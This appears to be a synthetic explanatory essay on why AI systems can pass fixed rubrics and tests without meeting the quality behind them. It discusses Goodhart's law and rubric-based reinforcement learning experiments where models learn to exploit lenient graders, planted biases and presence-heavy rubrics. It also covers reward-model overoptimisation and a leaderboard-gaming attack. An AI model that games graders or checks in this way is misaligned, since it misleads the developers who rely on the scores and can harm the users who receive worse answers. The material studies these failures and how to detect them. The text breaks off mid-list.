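# Why AI systems can pass fixed validation criteria without meeting the quality standard behind them

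## Validation criteria and the quality they stand for

Validation criteria are stated requirements that people check work against before they accept or use it. Surgeons have checklists, software teams have test suites, scientific conferences have review forms, and companies that train language models keep lists of what a good answer should contain. These criteria stand in for qualities that are hard to observe directly, such as the safety of an operation or the correctness of a paper. They describe things that are easier to observe and usually accompany those qualities.

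A developer can train an AI system against a list of validation criteria, pick the highest-scoring of a thousand outputs, or paste the list into the prompt. The resulting work may meet every criterion even though the quality those criteria stand for has stayed the same or gotten worse.

### Why institutions write criteria down

The alternative is to ask an expert whether the work is good. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this for OpenAI on a large scale. They gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals in the same occupation compare the results with a human expert's work, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. If experts did them one at a time, evaluating a single model took roughly 2,000 hours of their time. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the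 time. An automated grader was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend the human comparison.

Once an expert has written down what a correct result must contain, a language model can check any number of submissions against those requirements. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks from 83 occupations, including surveying and radiology. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the problem and writing the requirements, which averaged 71 per task. This work takes 600 to 1,600 hours in total but is done only once. The language model does not need the source files, because each requirement states the expected value. In a trial on 50 tasks, human experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 99.8% of the requirements they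 checked, and the language model matched them on 96.2%.

The two agreement figures can't be compared directly because they cover different kinds of judgment. Singh and colleagues kept only the more heavily weighted requirements for their trial, to focus on fact, quantity and structure. Experts should nearly always agree on whether a table lists the right five buildings, since that question has one answer. But their view of which report is better depends on how they weigh accuracy against layout and relevance. The 99.8% is therefore good evidence that the requirements are clear, but it doesn't show whether a report that meets all 71 is good.

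Criteria are also open to inspection. An author whose paper a journal rejects can see which requirement it missed and dispute the decision. Shan and Shao (2026) make a similar point about AI training in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They say developers turned to written criteria because a single overall score does not show why an answer did well, whereas a list does, and because developers can add or reweight items to control what they reward.

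Reviewers also rely on proxies because they don't have time to check everything. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models a scientific venue as a queue. It defines verification pressure as the number of claims that arrive, multiplied by the effort needed to check one decisively and divided by the checking capacity. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, a decisive check takes 10 hours and the reviewers have 2,000 hours between them. The pressure is 5, so reviewers can properly check one paper in five and have to judge the rest on signals that are quicker to assess, such as benchmark scores and completed checklists. The model is deliberately simple, but it seems right that language models raise the pressure, since they make papers easier to write and don't by themselves give reviewers more hours.

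### Criteria, graders and scores

A *criterion* is one stated requirement that someone checks a piece of work against. A *checklist* is a list of criteria that someone, often the author of the work, answers yes or no. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a piece of work. The *grader* is the person, program or language model that decides whether the work meets each criterion. Papers on AI training often call it a "verifier" or "judge". The *target quality* is what the criteria are meant to indicate, such as whether an answer is correct, useful and safe.

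Measurement specialists use the word "criterion" differently. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, defines a criterion as anything that can be measured directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, and a construct as something abstract that can only be inferred, such as intelligence. Most target qualities are constructs in this sense, so connecting a high score to them requires separate evidence.

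Turning verdicts into a score is simple. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight *w* and record the grader's verdict *g* as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. When all the weights are positive,

score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

which runs from 0 to 1. When a developer optimises a system against this number, it is the *proxy score*. A *reference score* comes from a stronger or independent assessment and serves as a check on the proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues took theirs from three leading language models made by different companies, and they are careful to call it a stronger reference and not the truth.

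Criteria are *static* when their content stays the same from one use to the next, so that a system can adapt to them. They can be static even when every question has its own rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on five passes through about 12,500 medical questions, and each question kept the same rubric on every pass. Keeping criteria secret protects them only partly, since a developer who sees nothing but the scores can still keep whatever changes raise them. Criteria also save labor only if they stay fixed. Google DeepMind's hours of expert work are worthwhile because nobody has to repeat them for each new submission.

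### A five-item rubric for a medical answer

Suppose that an adult with a fever asks how to take paracetamol, and that a doctor has written a rubric with five items of equal weight. The answer should:

1. give the adult dose, 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours;
2. state the limit of 4 g in 24 hours;
3. say when to see a doctor;
4. recommend drinking fluids;
5. explain why the body produces a fever.

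A short answer correctly gives the dose, the limit and the advice about seeing a doctor. It meets three of the five items and scores 0.6. A long answer meets all five and scores 1.0, but it also wrongly says that cold-and-flu sachets do not count towards the daily limit. Many of those sachets contain paracetamol, so a reader who believes the claim could take an overdose and damage their liver. The grader still applied the criteria correctly, because no item mentions sachets and item 2 requires only that the answer state the 4 g limit.

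Anyone who picks the higher-scoring answer picks the dangerous one. The rubric also generally favours longer answers. All five items reward the presence of something, so an extra sentence can earn a point but never lose one, even if it is wrong. Real training runs can have the same problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a similar additive rubric raised the coverage of medical answers by 5 points while their appropriateness fell by 28.

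Adding an item about sachets puts the short answer ahead only if the penalty is heavier than −2. Under the scoring rule of Mahmoud and colleagues, an undesirable property carries a negative weight, and an answer that avoids the property earns the absolute value of that weight. With a weight of −1, the short answer scores 4/6, or 0.67, and the long, dangerous answer still scores higher, at 5/6, or 0.83. At −2, the two tie at 5/7. The doctor also has to think of sachets beforehand, and an answer could make countless other false claims about paracetamol.

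### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described this problem long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen.

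The economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that July, proposing that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart’s law*, recalls the remark as a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia lists *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper from that conference, as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is snappier and more absolute, since Goodhart spoke only of a tendency.

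The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with reaching it first. According to Campbell's law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it becomes subject to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about distorting social processes goes beyond Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where a school system paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test items, so the scores stopped indicating what the pupils knew, and the teaching suffered as well.

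Neither law explains why the relationship breaks. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The **regressional** form of Goodhart's law occurs because a score is quality plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, work that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point above average in quality. This happens even with an unbiased grader and honest authors, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

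In the **extremal** case, the relationship holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds faster than its makers designed it for. Likewise, covering more of the paracetamol rubric may well correlate with knowing more medicine among answers of 100 words, but may not among answers of 2,000 words.

In the **causal** case, people who rely on a measure intervene to raise it in a way that doesn't improve the quality it stands for. A teacher who alters grades can raise them without improving learning. A developer who adds "mention fluids and explain fever" to a prompt helps the model meet two criteria without adding to its medical knowledge.

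In the **adversarial** case, someone with other goals responds to the measure. The standard story, which may be a legend, is that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this mechanism.

### Accident, optimisation and deception

People tend to call all such failures "gaming", which obscures their different causes. The long paracetamol answer could have arisen in at least three ways.

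A pharmacist who has never seen the rubric might write an answer that passes it but is wrong about sachets. She passes by being thorough, without aiming at the criteria, and her error is accidental. If the pharmacists and the questions stay much the same, such errors occur at a fairly steady rate. A hospital can estimate that rate by having experts reread a sample of the answers that passed, and the estimate should still be roughly right next month.

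A developer might train a model with the rubric score as its reward. Long answers that touched on everything earned high scores, so training makes the model more likely to write them, even if neither the developer nor the model intends it. Keeping only the highest-scoring of a hundred drafts has a similar effect without any learning. Researchers interviewed by the University of Bonn (2023) see one general principle behind failures of this kind, from test scores to peacock feathers, which evolved without any intention.

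AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the proxy score without raising the target quality, or while lowering it. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring the true objective to fall. Neither definition requires a culprit, despite the word "hacking". Unlike in the pharmacist's error, the gap between score and quality can widen as optimisation continues, so an audit done before training is a poor guide to the gap afterwards.

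Deliberate deception requires someone who knows that the work falls short and presents it as sound. A supplier might know that the sentence about sachets is false and submit the answer anyway because it passes. You et al. cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which invented justifications could get past an AI assistant for the authors' checklist. How much deception to expect depends partly on what it costs the deceiver. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a predictive system that learns from honest data, after which people can alter, at a known cost, the data it uses about them.

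The answer's text is identical in all these histories, so nobody can tell them apart by reading it. A charge of deception requires evidence of what the author knew, from drafts, messages or, for an AI system, perhaps its recorded reasoning. The right remedy also depends on the history, because penalties may deter the supplier but will not correct the pharmacist's mistaken belief, and in a training run there may be nobody to deter.

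### Where criteria let bad work through

One weak point is the grader. Suppose item 3 required the answer to name two warning signs, and the grader passed an answer that named one. A more careful grader with the same rubric would catch this. Mahmoud and colleagues make this kind of comparison to isolate grader error.

In the sachet example, by contrast, the fault lies in what the list omits, so every competent grader who applies the five items will give the long answer 1.0. To find the problem, someone has to judge the answer without the rubric and see whether the preference reverses. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran this comparison. Even when the model had been trained with a strong grader, judges with the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges without the rubric preferred the original.

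Reuse can weaken criteria that had neither fault at first. A rubric may separate good answers from bad ones very well when the doctor writes it, before anyone has adapted to it. After a year of training, selection and prompting against the same five items, nearly every answer may meet them, including careless ones, and a score of 1.0 is then much weaker evidence that an answer is safe.

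## Training a model against a fixed rubric

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a language model by rewarding its answers in proportion to the rubric criteria that a grader says they meet. This puts far more pressure on a rubric than ordinary marking does. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote 16 answers to every question on each of its five passes, so the grader applied the same rubrics to about a million answers.

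Developers use rubrics when no program can check the answer. A program can check a sum against an answer key or run tests on code, but there is no answer key for a patient's question about chest pain. Rubrics can also help where a key exists, because an answer key doesn't cover the reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that one team got better results by combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones than by using either alone.

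### From criteria to an update

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, assembled about 20,000 medical questions at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI training. A language model wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer. One question concerns a 65 kg man whose blood has become dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because rapid correction is risky. Slightly shortened, the rubric reads:

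| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid complications | 4 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower, safer dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 |
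| Fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 |

Training starts with the model writing a group of answers to the question. The grader then gives each answer a verdict *g* of 1 or 0 on every criterion. Written out in full, with negative weights for undesirable properties, the scoring rule of Mahmoud and colleagues is:

reward = [sum of *w*·*g* over positive weights + sum of |*w*|·(1 − *g*) over negative weights] / [sum of |*w*| over all criteria]

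Suppose an answer recommends giving the entire 780 mEq at once, which is five times the intended dose. Its calculation and patient data are correct, and it describes the acidosis as severe, but it omits any caution or mention of risk. A strict grader credits only the formula and the patient data, so the reward is 8/23, or 0.35. A lax grader also credits the calculation steps and the word "severe", even though the answer leaves out the safer dose and the caution, which raises the reward to 13/23, or 0.57.

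The training algorithm next compares the answers within the group. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The training algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the group averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the dangerous answer has an advantage of −1.0 under the strict grader and +1.2 under the lax one. A grading error on two minor criteria therefore makes the dangerous answer more likely instead of less likely.

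In these training runs, the model receives only the question, not the rubric. Because it can't look up what a particular doctor wanted, it learns habits that raise its score across thousands of rubrics, such as covering more topics or telling the reader to see a doctor.

### Over-optimisation before rubrics

AI researchers first studied this kind of problem closely in reward models. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it scores answers by predicting which one a person would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how far a developer can push such a score before quality suffers. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models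 on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, although the proxy score kept climbing. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The curves were

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

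Best-of-*n* means generating *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Roughly, α describes how much early optimisation helps and β how quickly it starts to hurt. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Halving β doubles both the peak gold score and how far a developer can optimise before the score starts to fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log *d* = α/β − 1.

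Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve on up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted its course up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while a larger language model exploited the proxy about as much as a smaller one. They also showed that bell-shaped noise in the proxy can't by itself explain a fall in the gold score. Under such noise, the regressional form of Goodhart's law makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it should still rise.

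*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the set-up with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best fit uses the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a function that flattens very quickly. If this result holds more widely, collecting more preference data is an expensive way to get a proxy that withstands optimisation.

### Two graders and a reference panel

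Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether a rubric might be harder to exploit than a reward model because it is more explicit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. For each subject, they compared training with a weak grader to training with a strong one, keeping all other settings the same. The rubrics came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection.

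The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. Before training, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the majority view of a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its mistakes were passing criteria that should have failed, which it did on 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. Developers often choose weak graders anyway because they are much cheaper to run.

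Training used only the grader's score. Every 25 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and had the panel score its answers to 300 held-out questions per field. The panel used the same rubrics, so any difference between the two scores came from the grading.

They also wanted to know what the model was gaining at each stage. Their *exploitation rate* looks only at criteria that the training grader has just started to credit:

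exploitation rate = (sum of *w*·*N*·*J*) / (sum of *w*·*N*)

Here *N* is 1 if the grader credits a criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one, and *J* is 1 if all three panel models reject it. If the grader newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion is not counted as exploited if even one panel model accepts it.

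### When the grader is wrong

Under the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, all three panel models rejected most of what the model appeared to be learning. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong grader, the exploitation rate stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend.

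Some of those wrong credits are probably noise. A grader that makes random mistakes will sometimes fail a criterion at one checkpoint and pass it at the next, and each such flip counts as a new credit. As real improvement runs out, flips make up a larger share of the new credits, so the rate could rise somewhat even if the model had learned nothing about the grader's weaknesses. But random flips in both directions cancel out, leaving the average reward flat. In the weak-grader runs, the average reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, which noise doesn't explain.

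Model size doesn't explain the exploitation either. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with versions of the model two and four times as large. The panel scored these higher overall, but their exploitation rates again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, showed a similar decline. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. Its physician-written criteria carry positive or negative points. A model's score on a conversation is the total points for the criteria its answer meets, divided by the positive points available, so errors can lower the score. On a fixed sample of 1,000 conversations, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450.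 The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of that gain. Each configuration was trained only once, so the peak might come earlier or later in another run.

The researchers also looked at how the graders went wrong. GPT-5.4 described the error in each of 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate all three.

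In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion. For example, an answer might show the steps to 780 mEq but omit the safer dose. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer did not state. If an answer recommended 150 mEq without giving a reason, for instance, the grader might supply the explanation about avoiding complications. In the remaining 29%, it matched too loosely, as it would by accepting "a cautious dose of bicarbonate" where the rubric requires about 150 mEq over four hours.

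The weak grader made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking rubrics is difficult in general, not just for one model. That seems plausible, though the same model labelled all the cases, which could make them look more alike than they are. Compound criteria at least have an obvious remedy, which is to split them into single requirements.

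On about 3,200 criteria in each field, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 for agreement with human experts, on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement and passes and fails count equally. The strong grader scored 80, so this comparison gives no reason to rank it below the panel. The panel may therefore be wrong in some cases where it rejects a criterion that the strong grader credits, and the 15–28% may include some legitimate credits. The weak grader scored only 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The difference between the weak and strong runs is therefore more reliable than the exact rate in either.

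### When the rubric leaves something out

A better grader can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down, and the strong grader did not prevent the reversal of preferences mentioned earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this reversal on 500 medical questions. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

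The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Overall quality fell according to all three judges. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the strong grader reduced the fall from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

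The probable reason is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that *presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of all the weight was for specific assertions, such as a statement about how blood volume changes in pregnancy. Only 8.6% was for *absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content. All five items in the paracetamol rubric were presence-based.

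After training, the answers met more of the presence-based criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) but slightly fewer of the absence-based ones (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which is unsurprising because a model can easily add one to any medical answer. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. Hard questions tend to have both fewer met criteria and more errors, so the researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). The model therefore seems to have made more errors because it wrote much more, and as the paracetamol example showed, a single false claim can be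 enough to hurt someone.

The judges' instructions defined factual correctness by the number of errors, with a 7 for none and a 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long would score lower even at the same error rate. The instructions also ranked a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is reasonable for medicine, but it describes almost exactly the fault that the researchers suspected. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often. No human experts repeated the comparison.

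Mahmoud and colleagues are cautious about the cause. They did not retrain with reweighted rubrics or more penalties, so their evidence is a correlation between presence-heavy rubrics, longer answers and lower ratings. Other work does change the rubrics. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before training starts, and a method called Rubric Dropout omits a random part of the criteria at every step.

HealthBench provides a partial check because its rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. On its questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers link the weaker effects to the more balanced rubrics, but that can't explain the smaller drop in rating, because the judges never saw HealthBench's rubrics and the model hadn't trained on them. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, to about 3,400 characters. Over the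 same training, the HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. HealthBench is therefore a useful check on a lenient grader, but its score can still rise while judges without a rubric rate the answers as worse.

### Deciding when to stop

If quality peaks partway through training, a developer can't find the peak from the training reward, because under the weak grader the reward was highest at or near the end of every run. The panel can find the peak, but this requires three expensive models to check every criterion at every checkpoint.

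Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that they call the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten answers per question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then compute how probable those same answers are for the model with the rubric and without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

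A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the model is given the rubric, which describes what they should contain. As the gap approaches zero, what the model writes without the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it.

The gap measures progress towards a high and fairly stable target because the answers written with the rubric are good by the panel's standard from the start. In medicine, the panel gave the original model 0.75 when the model could see the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak grader never raised the model's score without the criteria above 0.38.

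Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. For the three model sizes with the weak grader, stopping training at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the highest training reward. The benefit is modest because the panel's score fell only slowly after its peak.

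The signal misses the same things as the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have kept training and ended up with the medical model that judges who didn't see the rubric liked less than the original.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training a grader has many biases at once, and nobody knows exactly what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a known bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes the reward as

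training reward = clean rubric score + α × *b*

where *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. With α at 0.5, a mediocre answer with the feature can earn as much as a perfect one without it. Since CHERRL records the clean score separately, the researchers can see when the model begins to chase the bonus.

The researchers planted one preference at a time, for certain words, a friendly closing tone, self-praise or a rigid format. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of preference and dataset. They defined its onset as the first step at which the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the preferred feature was common among top-scoring answers.

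| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that, during the first 60 steps, the feature was more common in answers that did the task well. A ratio below 1 means it was more common in poor answers. Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns to exploit a bias sooner when the feature accompanies good answers, because training reinforces both together. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early on, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it.

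Six runs are a small sample, and the ratios depend on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for words on HealthBench. By the researchers' argument, the model should have found the format first, but it found the words 210 steps earlier.

How often the model initially produces the feature probably matters too. The two combinations without hacking were a friendly tone in instruction-following and a rigid format in medical answers, each rare in its setting. In experiments on mathematics, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) multiplied how often a model produced each type of fake answer by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the type with the highest product.

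The planted biases hurt performance. Training on HealthBench with the clean score alone raised the benchmark result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the added bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The bonuses for words and tone did less harm. Those models scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the original model but worse than the one trained on the clean score. After training on VerInstruct, all three hacked models did worse on an instruction-following benchmark than the untrained model.

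The clean score also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Because CHERRL uses a large and perfectly consistent bonus, it shows how a model finds and exploits a bias but not how often this happens with an ordinary grader.

But it is useful for testing ways to catch hacking, because the onset is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from different stages of training. Its best version detected all six cases and estimated the onset with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed three, even when it could see the reward. A friendly closing line, for example, looks harmless in one answer and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has come to include it.

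### Evidence that rubric training helps

Rubric training has also produced good results. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Compared with models whose grader simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, the best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench in relative terms, and 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than a separate rubric for each.

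The HealthBench figure should be treated with some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues later found this weak grader too generous. A model that had learned to get higher scores from it without giving better answers would also have scored higher in the evaluation. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

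The best method also replaced the reward formula above with a single overall rating, which the grader gave after reading the rubric. This left the grader free to mark down faults that the rubric didn't mention. Adding up the criteria by formula worked somewhat less well. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria that warn against particular mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. Rubrics may still need more penalties, though. The researchers suspect that their automatically written warnings were too vague to catch real errors, and HealthBench may not measure many of the errors that better warnings would prevent.

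Rubric training still improved the HealthBench score of the medical model that Mahmoud and his co-workers studied. The score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.277 after, even though the model was trained for too long with the weak grader. It would have risen further if training had stopped at step 200.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) offers stronger opposing evidence, since two of its five benchmarks compare whole answers without a checklist. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions. A 72-billion-parameter grader then scored pairs of answers against these checklists, and small programs helped check requirements such as word counts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to prefer the better answer in each pair improved on all five benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, one of the two that compare whole answers, its win rate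 against GPT-4 rose from 51.3% to 54.6%. With a correction for style, it rose from 42.8% to 48.4%.

Early versions of this training led to reward hacking, with models sometimes writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The developers responded by adding a requirement with the maximum weight to every checklist: the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a suitable tone. This requirement is largely about what an answer should leave out, including the kind of padding that spoiled the long medical answers.

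The training method may have mattered just as much. The model learned from pairs of answers collected beforehand, so training could not repeatedly reinforce whatever new answers the grader accepted, as GRPO does over hundreds of steps. The grader was also fairly strong, and the tasks were everyday instructions, where a false claim is usually less serious than in medicine. Because these factors all differed at once, the comparison can't show which of them kept the scores in line with quality.

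## Why repeated use makes a fixed test less informative

A fixed test can mislead even when its items are sound and it is graded without error. Every score depends partly on luck, so developers who reuse a test and keep whatever scores well on it are selecting partly for luck.

### The best of a thousand guessers

Suppose that 1,000 AI systems answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and that all of them guess. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its score varies around that with a standard deviation of

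√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the best guesser scores about 55%. A single guesser does this well less than once in 1,000 tries, so somebody who saw only the winner's score would reasonably conclude that it knew something. On 1,000 fresh questions, its expected score is 50% again.

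This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law in a case where the systems don't differ in quality. Adding systems raises the top score only slowly, and the best of a million guessers would score just under 58%. Adding questions lowers it. With 4,000 questions, the best of 1,000 guessers would score about 52.6%. Selection also distorts results much less when the systems really differ. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, a system that scored 10 points above average on the original test would be expected to have a true accuracy about 9 points above average. Luck matters most when a developer chooses among near-identical candidates, such as checkpoints from one training run.

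If somebody draws up the list of systems before seeing any scores, it is possible to limit the error in advance. For *k* systems and *n* items, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

For 1,000 systems and 1,000 questions, there is at least a 95% chance that every score lies within 7.3 percentage points of its system's true accuracy. For a million systems, the margin is 9.4 points. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of systems.

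### Learning from earlier scores

Developers rarely decide in advance which systems they will test. They look at a score, change something and try again. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls the resulting problem *adaptive overfitting* and warns that once a test set has leaked information to a developer, it can never strictly be a test set again. The bound above no longer applies, because chance features of the test set have influenced the next system.

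Blum and Hardt demonstrate the danger with an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition, where participants submit answers and see their score but not the correct answers. The attacker:

1. submits many sheets of random answers;
2. keeps the sheets that score above 50%;
3. answers each question with the majority vote of the sheets kept.

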